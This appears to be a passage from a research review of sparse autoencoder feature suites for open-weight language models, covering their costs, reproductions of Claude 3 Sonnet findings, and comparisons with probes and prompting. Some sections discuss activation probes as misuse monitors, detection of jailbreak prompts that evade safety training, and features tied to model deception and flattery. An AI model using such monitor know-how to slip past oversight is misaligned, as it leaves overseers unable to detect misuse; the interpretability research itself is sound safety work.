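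Goodfire removed harmful features before release, most of them related to graphic descriptions of crimes. It removed about 30% of the features from its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary and 3.5% from the 70B one, including dead features. Safety researchers can request the missing features. Researchers studying how a model represents harmful requests therefore have to go through Goodfire for this data, even though the language model is public.

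In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a successor to Gemma Scope that covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every autoencoder also has a version adapted to the chat models. The suite has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features for every layer, and of up to a million for four layers of each model. According to Google DeepMind (2025), producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first suite. The company also said it trained more than a trillion parameters in total, in a statement quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*.

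The suite also includes tools aimed at cross-layer superposition, in which one concept is spread over several layers. *Transcoders* predict a block's output from its input through sparse features, and *cross-layer transcoders* do this for many layers at once. *Crosscoders* reconstruct the activations of several layers with one set of features. The number of weights in such models grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation needed by starting from trained single-layer models and computing only with active features, but they still trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma models.

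In the first suite, some features were active on a large share of tokens. The new suite used an extra penalty that eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. Wider dictionaries and a higher L0 improved reconstruction but had little effect on automated interpretability scores, at least on Gemma 3 1B.

The Qwen Team, which makes Alibaba's open-weight models, followed in May 2026 with *Qwen-Scope* (2026). It covers the residual stream at all layers of seven models, with 544 autoencoders of 32,000 to 128,000 features each. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights on each token. Nearly all the autoencoders have a negligible number of dead features. The team presented the suite as a tool for developing models and used it, for example, to stop a model from slipping into Chinese when answering in English.

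Google and the Qwen Team trained their sparse autoencoders on text from the same source as the language models' own training data. Neither company publishes that data, so outside researchers can't do the same. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) came across the effect of this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, when they ran Gemma Scope's 131,000-feature dictionaries for the 9B model on 10 million tokens of public text. On average, 15% of the features never fired. The figure fell to 5% with passages as long as those used in training and to 1% with text closer to the training data, so an outsider could easily mistake working features for dead ones.

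### The suites beside the Sonnet and GPT-4 runs

| Autoencoders | Language model | Features per dictionary | Training tokens per dictionary | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, size not public | 1M, 4M and 34M | Not public | No |
| OpenAI, June 2024 | GPT-4, size not public | 16M | 40 billion | No, only for GPT-2 small |
| Gemma Scope, August 2024 | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | 16K to 1M | 4 to 16 billion | Yes |
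| Llama Scope, October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 32K and 128K | Not stated | Yes |
| EleutherAI, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 262K | 8.5 billion | Yes |
| Goodfire, early 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 65K | Not stated | Yes, minus removed features |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16K to 1M | Not stated | Yes |
| Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | 32K to 128K | Not stated | Yes |

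The largest public dictionaries in the table are the same size as the smallest one Anthropic trained on Sonnet. Many of the Sonnet findings came from that dictionary, so outsiders could use the public ones to look for the same kinds of features. The suites were too small for studying the rarest concepts.

No single quality measure allows a fair ranking of the suites. Lieberum and colleagues noted that the field had not agreed on one, and McDougall and colleagues made the same point a year later. The groups also used different text, layers and sparsity levels.

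### Finding one feature among millions

A dictionary file contains only numbers, so someone looking for a feature about medical advice can't tell from the file which of the millions of entries to try. Neuronpedia, a free website, gives each feature a page with a description and the passages that activate it most. Visitors can also enter their own text to see which features activate, and steer some models in the browser. Google DeepMind used the site for public demonstrations of both Gemma suites.

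According to Neuronpedia's blog *The Residual Stream*, the site released its code as open source in March 2025, along with 4 terabytes of data. Support for large models took longer. Neuronpedia dates Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B release to February 2025 but didn't support the model until that November, when it called it the site's biggest yet.

The descriptions come from automated interpretability, which used to be too expensive for whole dictionaries. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. It estimated that its own open-source pipeline would cost $1,300 using Llama 3.1 or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

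In the later version by Paulo and colleagues, the pipeline first runs the language model and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens and records where each feature fires. It then shows Llama 3.1 70B forty short passages for each feature, with the activating tokens marked, and asks for a short description. This step costs about $200 per million features. Finally, another model call tests the description on new passages, in one of two main ways:

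- In *detection*, the model reads whole passages and picks out the ones that should activate the feature.
- In *fuzzing*, every passage has some tokens marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right place.

In *simulation*, the older method, a language model predicts the feature's activation on every token. Scoring one feature on 100 passages takes nearly 500,000 input tokens and 47,000 output tokens with the standard form of simulation, but 17,000 input and 240 output tokens with detection. A cheaper form of simulation needs the probabilities of the prompt tokens, which the providers of the best closed models did not share.

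The cheaper tests, fuzzing and detection, seemed to be no worse than simulation. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 passages. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Writing the descriptions did not need a frontier model, since those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by Llama, and both were about as good as a person's.

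The pipeline's 32-token passages are too short to explain a feature that depends on a long context. Some features are also easier to describe by what they make the model write. One in Gemma 2 9B promotes words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. Paulo and colleagues added a test that steers the model and checks whether the description fits the resulting text. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test.

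Since then, the price of describing features has depended more on the choice of model and the amount of checking than on the year. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the EleutherAI pipeline with GPT-4.1 on 540 features, at a cost of about $5 for descriptions and $45 for scoring. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports about 2.35 cents per feature with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a program that revises each description four times, for 0.6 cents per feature with the small model GPT-4o mini. A single attempt would cost 1/34 as much, or about $180 per million features, which is close to the 2024 price.

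| Work done on each feature | Cost per feature | Cost for 30 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Description only, Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | $0.0002 | $6,000 |
| Detection and fuzzing, Llama 70B (2024) | $0.013 | $380,000 |
| Standard simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | $2.19 | $66 million |
| Description and scoring, GPT-4.1 (2025) | $0.093 | $2.8 million |
| Four rounds of revision, GPT-4o mini (2026) | $0.006 | $180,000 |
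| Description and scoring, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini (2026) | $0.0235 | $700,000 |

The last column scales each price up to a suite the size of Gemma Scope. A university could afford to describe every feature but not to check every description, though few projects need to check them all. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, an average prompt produced 5,190 feature activations in Gemma 2 2B, which would cost about $120 to describe and score. Keeping only the 100 most important reduces the cost to $2.35 at most.

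### Who could pay for a suite

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10²². This is about 175,000 GPU-hours on GPUs that sustain 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a third of an A100's peak. At an assumed $2 per hour, that would cost $350,000. An outsider would have spent more on storage. At $20 per terabyte per month, a typical cloud price, storing Gemma Scope's 20 pebibytes costs about $450,000 a month, and storing Gemma Scope 2's 110 petabytes costs about $2.2 million a month.

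By the same arithmetic, training the 128 larger Llama Scope dictionaries would cost about $4,600 per billion tokens, and perhaps twice that if each run recomputed Llama's activations. An academic group can afford this, which helps explain why Fudan could build a suite and why it avoided storing activations. The cost is still too high for most individual researchers. EleutherAI's pipeline relied on a grant from Open Philanthropy and compute from the cloud company CoreWeave.

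Staffing seems to have been less of an obstacle. Gemma Scope has 10 authors, Gemma Scope 2 has six, and EleutherAI's pipeline paper has four, compared with 26 for *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The Gemma teams could, however, draw on Google's existing code and infrastructure.

Compute and storage were the main barrier for outside researchers, and a few organisations removed much of it by publishing their results. This left outside researchers dependent on those organisations' choices. Google and the Qwen Team decided which of their models to release and which of those to train autoencoders on. Fudan and EleutherAI could choose which models to train autoencoders on, but only from those a company had already made public.

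### How far the studied models were behind

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, allows a rough comparison of the models. Developers publish their own scores and prompt their models differently, so gaps of a few points mean little. Google reported about 71% for Gemma 2 9B, and Meta about 67% for Llama 3.1 8B. Anthropic had reported 79% for Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI 86% for GPT-4 and 70% for the older GPT-3.5. By this measure, the models that outsiders could study most thoroughly in late 2024 were at about the level of GPT-3.5, which had come out almost two years earlier.

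Larger open-weight models were closer. Meta reported 86% for Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, which matched GPT-4's score from 21 months before and was well above Claude 3 Sonnet's. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was only months behind OpenAI's best reasoning models on mathematics and programming tests. By the spring of 2025, outsiders could download features for models at least as capable as the one Anthropic had studied a year earlier.

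The feature suites for stronger models had thinner coverage. Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B describes one of 80 layers with about 65,000 features, while Gemma Scope has several dictionaries for every layer of a much less capable 2B model. A researcher who wanted to follow a computation from start to finish had to use a weak model. Qwen-Scope narrowed this gap in 2026 by covering all 64 layers of a 27B chat model, but with only 80,000 features per layer.

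## Which Claude 3 Sonnet findings were reproduced on open-weight models

Researchers tested the Sonnet findings mostly on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which came out within about ten weeks of Anthropic's paper. They used versions with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which were clearly weaker than Sonnet, so any finding they reproduced can be found without a frontier model. The reproductions were easier in one respect, because the researchers already knew what to look for.

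### Features against neurons

On Sonnet, 100 random features had scored higher on automated interpretability than 100 random neurons. Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature or neuron, their pipeline used 100 passages that activated it and 100 that did not. Neurons are active on far more tokens than features are, so the researchers counted only the most active neurons on each token, which improved the neurons' scores.

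| Units scored | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Features of an untrained autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

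Llama's neurons scored no higher than the features of an untrained autoencoder. The gap between features and neurons was smaller on Gemma, where the best quarter of neurons scored higher than the worst quarter of features. These controls don't resolve the concern raised by Bricken and colleagues, who got high scores from an autoencoder trained on a language model with shuffled weights. The comparison shows that features are easier to describe than neurons, but it doesn't show how much of what the features describe comes from the language model's training.

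*Llama Scope* used GPT-4o to rate 768 features of Llama 3.1 8B, checked some by hand, and found about 10% uninterpretable. The ratings were based only on each feature's strongest activations, which makes the features seem more interpretable than they are.

This finding does not depend on a large model, since Bricken and colleagues had already reported it in a one-layer transformer. Cunningham and colleagues had also found that features were more interpretable than individual dimensions in Pythia-70M. In their tests, the advantage held even when the dictionary had fewer features than the model had dimensions, so at least part of it must come from finding better directions, not only from having more of them.

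### Features shared across languages

The Sonnet evidence was a single feature that ranked first in translations of one sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team studied a broader concept, toxic language, in 13 languages on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The team had 5,000 labelled texts per language and used 4,000 of them to find features. At each layer, it counted how often every feature fired on toxic and on clean texts, and kept the few with the largest difference. It then classified a new text as toxic if any of those features fired anywhere in it, with no further training.

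In English, the best layer of each model reached an F1 score above 0.90. The F1 score combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the rule flags. Half of the test texts were toxic, so flagging every text would have scored 0.67.

The team also searched for toxicity features in each language separately and compared the top ten. The lists overlapped most between European languages and in the middle layers. Features found in English detected toxicity well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. These scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on the test texts.

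The models also have features specific to one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* describes 540 of them in Llama 3.2 1B, across 15 languages. A feature that fires in several languages may not have the same function in each. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) examines this with causal tests of translation features in Gemma 2 and 3.

A model with 1.7 billion parameters is large enough to share features across languages, though only partially. Overlap and transfer were both somewhat better in the 8B model, but two models are too few to establish a trend that would predict more sharing in frontier models.

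### Text features that respond to images

Gemma 2 can't read images, so it allowed a cleaner test than Sonnet did. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to CLIP, a network that turns pictures into vectors. They trained only the connection, a single linear map, on about 595,000 captioned images and 665,000 instruction examples. Because neither network changed, Gemma kept the features it had learned from text, and the Gemma Scope autoencoders still applied.

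For each of 1,000 images, the three features most active on the image tokens were selected at every layer. GPT-4o then judged whether any of the three features' descriptions strongly matched something in the image. The match rate rose steeply in the middle layers and levelled off around layer 18 of 26. The reconstruction error and the number of active features settled at about the same depth.

This goes further than the Sonnet result because Gemma had never trained on an image. It is also weaker in one way, because the linear map is trained to turn pictures into something Gemma can use, so some agreement with text features is to be expected.

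*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same late alignment in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but not in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, image tokens activated too many features and were reconstructed badly at every layer, and the feature descriptions rarely matched the picture. Llama 3.1 8B is about as capable as Gemma 2 9B, so capability is unlikely to explain the difference. Kravets and colleagues think Llama's activation space is harder for a linear map to target.

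Adding the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the loss that trains the map solved the problem. On Gemma 2 2B, it also roughly tripled the match rate. But this method trains the map to fit the dictionary, so it can't show that images activate text features without the added loss term. The Llama result therefore still counts as a failed reproduction.

The same researchers tried to steer what Gemma 2 2B perceived in 100 photographs by subtracting the feature direction for an object or adding the direction for a different one. They changed only the image tokens that covered the object. With DINOv2, an image encoder that represents object locations well, 4 of 100 removals and 13 of 100 replacements failed when they used the extra loss term, compared with 88 and 97 with an ordinary map. Steering with a text feature that responds to a picture therefore doesn't necessarily change what the model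 perceives in it.

Two other studies used LLaVA, a family of open models that process images. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), images and text about the same thing activated overlapping features for most of the classes examined, though the paper presents this as exploratory. *Line of Sight* (2025) used autoencoders trained on both text and images, so it doesn't test whether features learned from text alone also respond to images.

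### Code errors

Sonnet's code-error feature fired on faulty programs in several languages, and steering it could make Sonnet correct a faulty one. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a related experiment on code that a model writes itself, using some features to detect incorrect programs and others to steer the model towards correct ones.

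Detection reached an F1 score of 0.821. How good that is depends on how often the model's programs failed. If 70% of them had failed, flagging every program as wrong would have scored about the same.

Steering did worse, fixing 4.04% of programs and corrupting 14.66%. If those are shares of the wrong and the right programs respectively, steering every answer would increase the number of correct programs only if the model were wrong more than 78% of the time. The paper therefore recommends steering only when the detector expects an error, or using the detector to alert a developer. These figures suggest that corrections like the one Templeton and colleagues showed are uncommon.

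None of this bears on Sonnet's addition feature, which tracked what a function does and not whether it works.

### Steering

Before the Sonnet work, Bricken and colleagues had steered a one-layer transformer to write Arabic-like text by increasing one feature's activation. *Qwen-Scope* reports similar demonstrations on Qwen3, including one in which a feature for classical Chinese was increased and the model continued a modern story in a classical style. Like the Golden Gate Bridge example, these are selected cases, and they don't show how many features behave this way.

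Paulo and colleagues tested steering with many features of Gemma 2 9B. They added each feature's direction while the model wrote up to eight tokens, adjusting the strength so that the interventions they compared shifted the model's predictions by the same amount. They then used Llama 3.1 8B to score how well a description fitted the resulting text. Trained features scored higher than those of a random autoencoder, especially for strong interventions. Scores in early layers were low throughout.

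The descriptions in this test came from each feature's effect on other prompts, not from the text that activates it. The result therefore shows that many features have an effect regular enough to describe, but it doesn't confirm the Sonnet demonstrations' implication that a feature named after its activating text will have the effect its name suggests.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, give reasons to doubt that it usually will. They used three kinds of autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed a feature in many contexts where it was active and recorded how the score of each possible next token changed:

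Δ = φ(reconstruction without the feature) − φ(full reconstruction)

φ is the rest of the model, which turns an activation into scores for the next token. Comparing two reconstructions keeps the autoencoder's own error out of the result. If a feature worked like a dial, Δ would point in the same direction in every context.

Few features came close to that. The researchers compared features used to recall facts, such as which country a city is in, with features that are active when the model copies a word or applies a rule given in the prompt. The fact features had fairly orderly effects, though usually along several directions. The copying and rule features had scattered effects, as expected if the right output changes from prompt to prompt.

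Removing a feature is a much smaller change than setting it to ten times its maximum, so these results don't contradict the Sonnet demonstrations, but they suggest that few features have a single, predictable effect. The Sonnet steering results held for selected features on models of every size tested, and researchers outside Anthropic, using a 2B model, tested how far those results generalise more thoroughly than Anthropic had.

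### Rare concepts and dictionary size

In the Sonnet dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when it occurred slightly less than once per F tokens, where F is the number of live features. If this also holds for open models, a Llama Scope dictionary with 128,000 features should start to miss concepts that occur less than about once in 130,000 tokens.

Llama Scope provides some evidence from open models that wider dictionaries find new concepts and don't just store common combinations of old ones. It examines the neighbours of a feature for harmful historical events, such as wars and pandemics. The larger dictionary had a feature that fired only on Brexit, while the closest feature in the smaller one covered historical movements in general. Llama Scope treats this as proof, but it is one example and could equally be feature splitting.

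Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of the features in Gemma Scope's 131,000-feature dictionaries fired at most 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with around 10% in the 16,000-feature dictionaries. So the larger dictionaries contain rarer features. Neither study counted how often particular concepts occur, which a test of the rule would require.

Researchers have access to the data needed to check this finding. Llama Scope's autoencoders were trained on SlimPajama, a public collection of text, so anyone can count how often a chemical element or a city appears in it. For the Pythia models, the language models' own training text is also public. A researcher could use these models to determine whether the frequency that matters is the one in the language model's training data or in the autoencoder's, which Templeton and colleagues could not settle.

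### Dangerous content, deception and flattery

The toxicity detectors show that a model with 1.7 billion parameters has features for harmful content. Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B also contained many such features until the company removed them.

The Qwen Team also showed that safety-related features are useful, which Templeton and colleagues had left open. It listed the safety-related features in one layer of Qwen3-8B and checked which of them a set of existing safety examples never activated. It then had a language model write new training examples from the descriptions of the missing features, and kept only the examples that activated them. The new examples covered 99.74% of the target features. Fine-tuning on 4,000 of them and 4,000 ordinary safety examples gave results close to fine-tuning on 120,000 ordinary ones.

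Toxicity is an easy case because it is usually visible in the words. Deception depends on how an answer relates to the information the model has, and flattery depends on how it relates to what the user wants to hear. The work on toxicity therefore doesn't settle whether a small model has features like the ones that made Sonnet produce flattery or plans to lie.

### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

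If models of different sizes learn the same features, research on a small one should apply to a large one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested this by fitting a map between the residual streams of two models:

h′ ≈ Ah + b

Here h is an activation in one model and h′ is the matching activation in the other. A feature with direction d in the first model has direction Ad in the second, so the same map can transfer a whole autoencoder. The researchers concluded that small and large models learn highly similar representations. Initializing a larger model's autoencoder with one transferred from a smaller model could halve the compute needed to train it. Linear probes and steering directions also kept working after transfer.

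This is good news for research on small models, but the method favours what the two models have in common. If the larger model has a wider residual stream, the map can't reach every direction in it. A concept that only the larger model has would also have no counterpart in the smaller model to map from, and the frontier-access claim is about such concepts.

Comparing dictionaries directly is harder, because two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features. EleutherAI trained pairs of autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting points. It then paired features across the two autoencoders to maximize their average similarity. Most feature pairs were either close matches or unrelated. On Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features had a match in the other autoencoder. The share tended to be higher for smaller models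 and smaller dictionaries.

If a Sonnet feature is missing from a Gemma dictionary, that is weak evidence that Gemma lacks the concept, since another dictionary trained on Sonnet might have missed it too. Finding a feature in a small model is much stronger evidence about whether the model has the concept than failing to find it.

### From the base model to the chat version

Most public autoencoder suites were trained on base models, while safety researchers usually care about the chat versions. Anthropic trained and studied its autoencoders on the fine-tuned Sonnet, so they only had to generalize from ordinary text to chats, not from a base model to its chat version.

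The Llama Scope team applied 64 of its autoencoders, two for each layer, to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using real conversations between people and chatbots. Only the two for the last layer did clearly worse than on the base model. At layer 15, replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the chat model. The team cautioned that the smaller increase doesn't necessarily mean a better fit, because predicting chat text may be less sensitive to reconstruction errors.

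*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports successful transfer on Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B after excluding abnormally large activations, which made up under 1% of the total. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's autoencoder raised the loss by 0.10 and explained 61% of the variance, compared with 0.08 and 69% for an autoencoder trained on the chat model. Transfer was worse in the other direction, where the chat autoencoder raised the base model's loss by 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the base model's own autoencoder.

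Base-model features failed to transfer to the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, and the post links this failure to the difference in weights between the two versions. Base-model features usually work in a chat model, but researchers have to check each model. Features that chat training created are the most likely to be missing from the base-model set.

### Verdicts

| Finding | First source | Reproduction on open models | Model size | Verdict |
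|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features clearer than neurons | Bricken and colleagues, one-layer model | Paulo and colleagues | 8B and 9B | Held |
| Features shared across languages | Templeton and colleagues | *Qwen-Scope* | 1.7B and 8B | Held in part; weak between distant languages |
| Text features respond to images | Templeton and colleagues | Venhoff and colleagues; Kravets and colleagues | 2B to 9B | Held on Gemma 2; failed on Llama 3.1 8B without extra training |
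| Code errors | Templeton and colleagues | *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* | Base and instruction-tuned models | Held in part; steering did more harm than good |
| Functions that add | Templeton and colleagues | None | None | Open |
| Steering works as expected | Bricken and colleagues, one-layer model | Paulo and colleagues; Hoang and colleagues | 2B and 9B | Held in part; few features have one consistent effect |
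| Concept frequency sets dictionary size | Templeton and colleagues | Indirect evidence from *Llama Scope* and Paulo and colleagues | 8B and 9B | Open |
| Toxic or dangerous content | Templeton and colleagues | *Qwen-Scope* | 1.7B and 8B | Held |
| Deception and flattery | Templeton and colleagues | None | None | Open |
| Features from ordinary text work in chats | Templeton and colleagues | *Llama Scope*; *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* | 0.5B to 8B | Held, even from base to chat model, except on the first Gemma 2B |

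## 2025–2026: Tests against simpler methods

Outside researchers had found readable features in open models of many sizes, but this didn't show that the dictionaries were useful. Templeton and colleagues had compared feature steering with a simpler method on seven concepts, chosen because feature steering worked on them. From January 2025, several groups compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on hundreds of concepts or datasets. Others tested whether the features reflect what the language model learned or mostly how the autoencoder was trained.

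### Steering and detection on AxBench

In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared about a dozen methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so Gemma Scope supposedly had a feature for each concept. GPT-4o mini wrote responses containing the concept as positive examples, and Gemma's ordinary responses served as negative examples. The supervised methods learned from 144 of these examples per concept.

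The simplest of these methods, *difference in means*, is the one Templeton and colleagues had tried. It finds a direction w by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Researchers can then detect the concept by taking the dot product of w with a new activation, or steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations. A *linear probe* instead learns the direction that best separates activations with the concept from those without it. ReFT-r1, a new method introduced in AxBench, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

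Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random passage containing the concept higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures are averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
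| Feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the passage | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| Feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | Not applicable | 0.615 |

Features chosen by their descriptions detected concepts poorly, but much of the problem was the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Counting words, which ignores Gemma's activations, worked about as well. The detection task may therefore be too easy to show which method best interprets a model's activations.

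For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero and at least 1 otherwise. Responses steered with features averaged 0.165, so at least 83% of them got a zero on at least one rating. Choosing the feature with labelled examples didn't improve steering.

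Telling the model in the prompt to include the concept worked best. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while the features' score hardly changed. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a frontier model follows instructions better, so prompting would probably be even harder to beat on one.

### A reply: choosing features that steer well

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), of the Technical University of Denmark, argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underrated the features. They labelled features without a language model, using the tags people give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. A feature matched a tag such as "baseball" if it fired on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely did so in other posts. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50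 best feature-tag pairs from each forum.

On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums steered about as well as light fine-tuning had on AxBench, but prompting still worked better. In one successful example, the researchers amplified an alcohol feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues sampled concepts at random from the descriptions, so their score shows how well a typical description predicts what a feature will do. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the best matches, so their result shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well. The selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions instead of getting new labels. But someone who wants to steer a model towards a particular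 concept can't count on it being among the 50 best.

The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the Llama Scope dictionaries. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of controlled damage, which makes it less useful in a product. They see more value in using it to check whether a feature's label is right. They also found faults in AxBench's automated judge. For example, it gave a feature for Spain no credit for making the model write a code comment in Spanish.

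### Probing on 113 datasets

Probes are useful in safety work because a classifier that takes little compute can monitor a model's activations for signs of misuse. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features make better probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

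Each feature-based probe was a logistic regression on 16 or 128 features from a public dictionary, chosen because their average values on the last token differed most between the two classes. The competing methods worked directly on the last token's activation and included ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on separate validation data, because anyone who tries enough autoencoders will find one that beats the other methods on the test data by chance. They did this once with the ordinary methods alone and once with feature-based probes added, then compared the test scores of the two choices. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a feature-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered the average score.

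They had expected features to help more in difficult conditions, where a probe limited to meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn chance patterns in the data. So they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, flipped up to half of the labels, or changed the kind of text in the test set. On average, the features didn't help in any of these conditions.

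One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't include this limitation.

These results disagreed with an experiment Anthropic published in October 2024, in which features slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Anthropic had used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which features did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the ordinary probe learn which tokens matter, and the share fell to 8.7%. They had no access to Anthropic's dataset, so they couldn't tell whether it was one of the few on which features do better.

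According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the project, features repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong enough alternative.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind group that had built Gemma Scope, reported a similar test on a safety problem. They tried to use layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. Some of the 4,046 training prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. Another 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks not found in the training set. Some of these prompts were harmless requests built around harmful text, such as asking the model to repeat a passage in capitals.

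An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. The best single feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. A probe on about 20 features fit them but did noticeably worse on the new kinds. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe with only a few readable inputs should be less able to pick up accidental patterns.

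The reconstruction was already missing some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on Gemma Scope's reconstructed activations instead of the originals had an AUROC only 0.002 lower on prompts like the training ones, but 0.048 lower on the new kinds of prompts. The original autoencoders for the chat model had not been trained on real conversations, and fine-tuning them on such conversations closed about half of the gap between features and the linear probe.

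Smith and colleagues could not tell why the features underperformed. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly. Or the dictionary may have missed or distorted the right concepts, which better training might fix.

After this, the group lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders and wrote that the field had probably invested too much in them. Besides this experiment, it cited the AxBench and probing results, a failed attempt to use features to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and known faults in the features. The group argued that if features were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. The few clear wins were in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in code.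 The group kept sparse autoencoders as one tool among several.

### Discovering concepts instead of detecting known ones

All of these tests start from a concept that a person has already labelled. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Peng and four coauthors whose title states the objection to this approach, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. Unlike supervised methods, sparse autoencoders don't need a person to specify the concept in advance.

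Both groups that reported negative results had examples of this kind. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, a feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well. The researchers found that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They doubted they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. Fixing the data presumably made the linear probe generalise better too.

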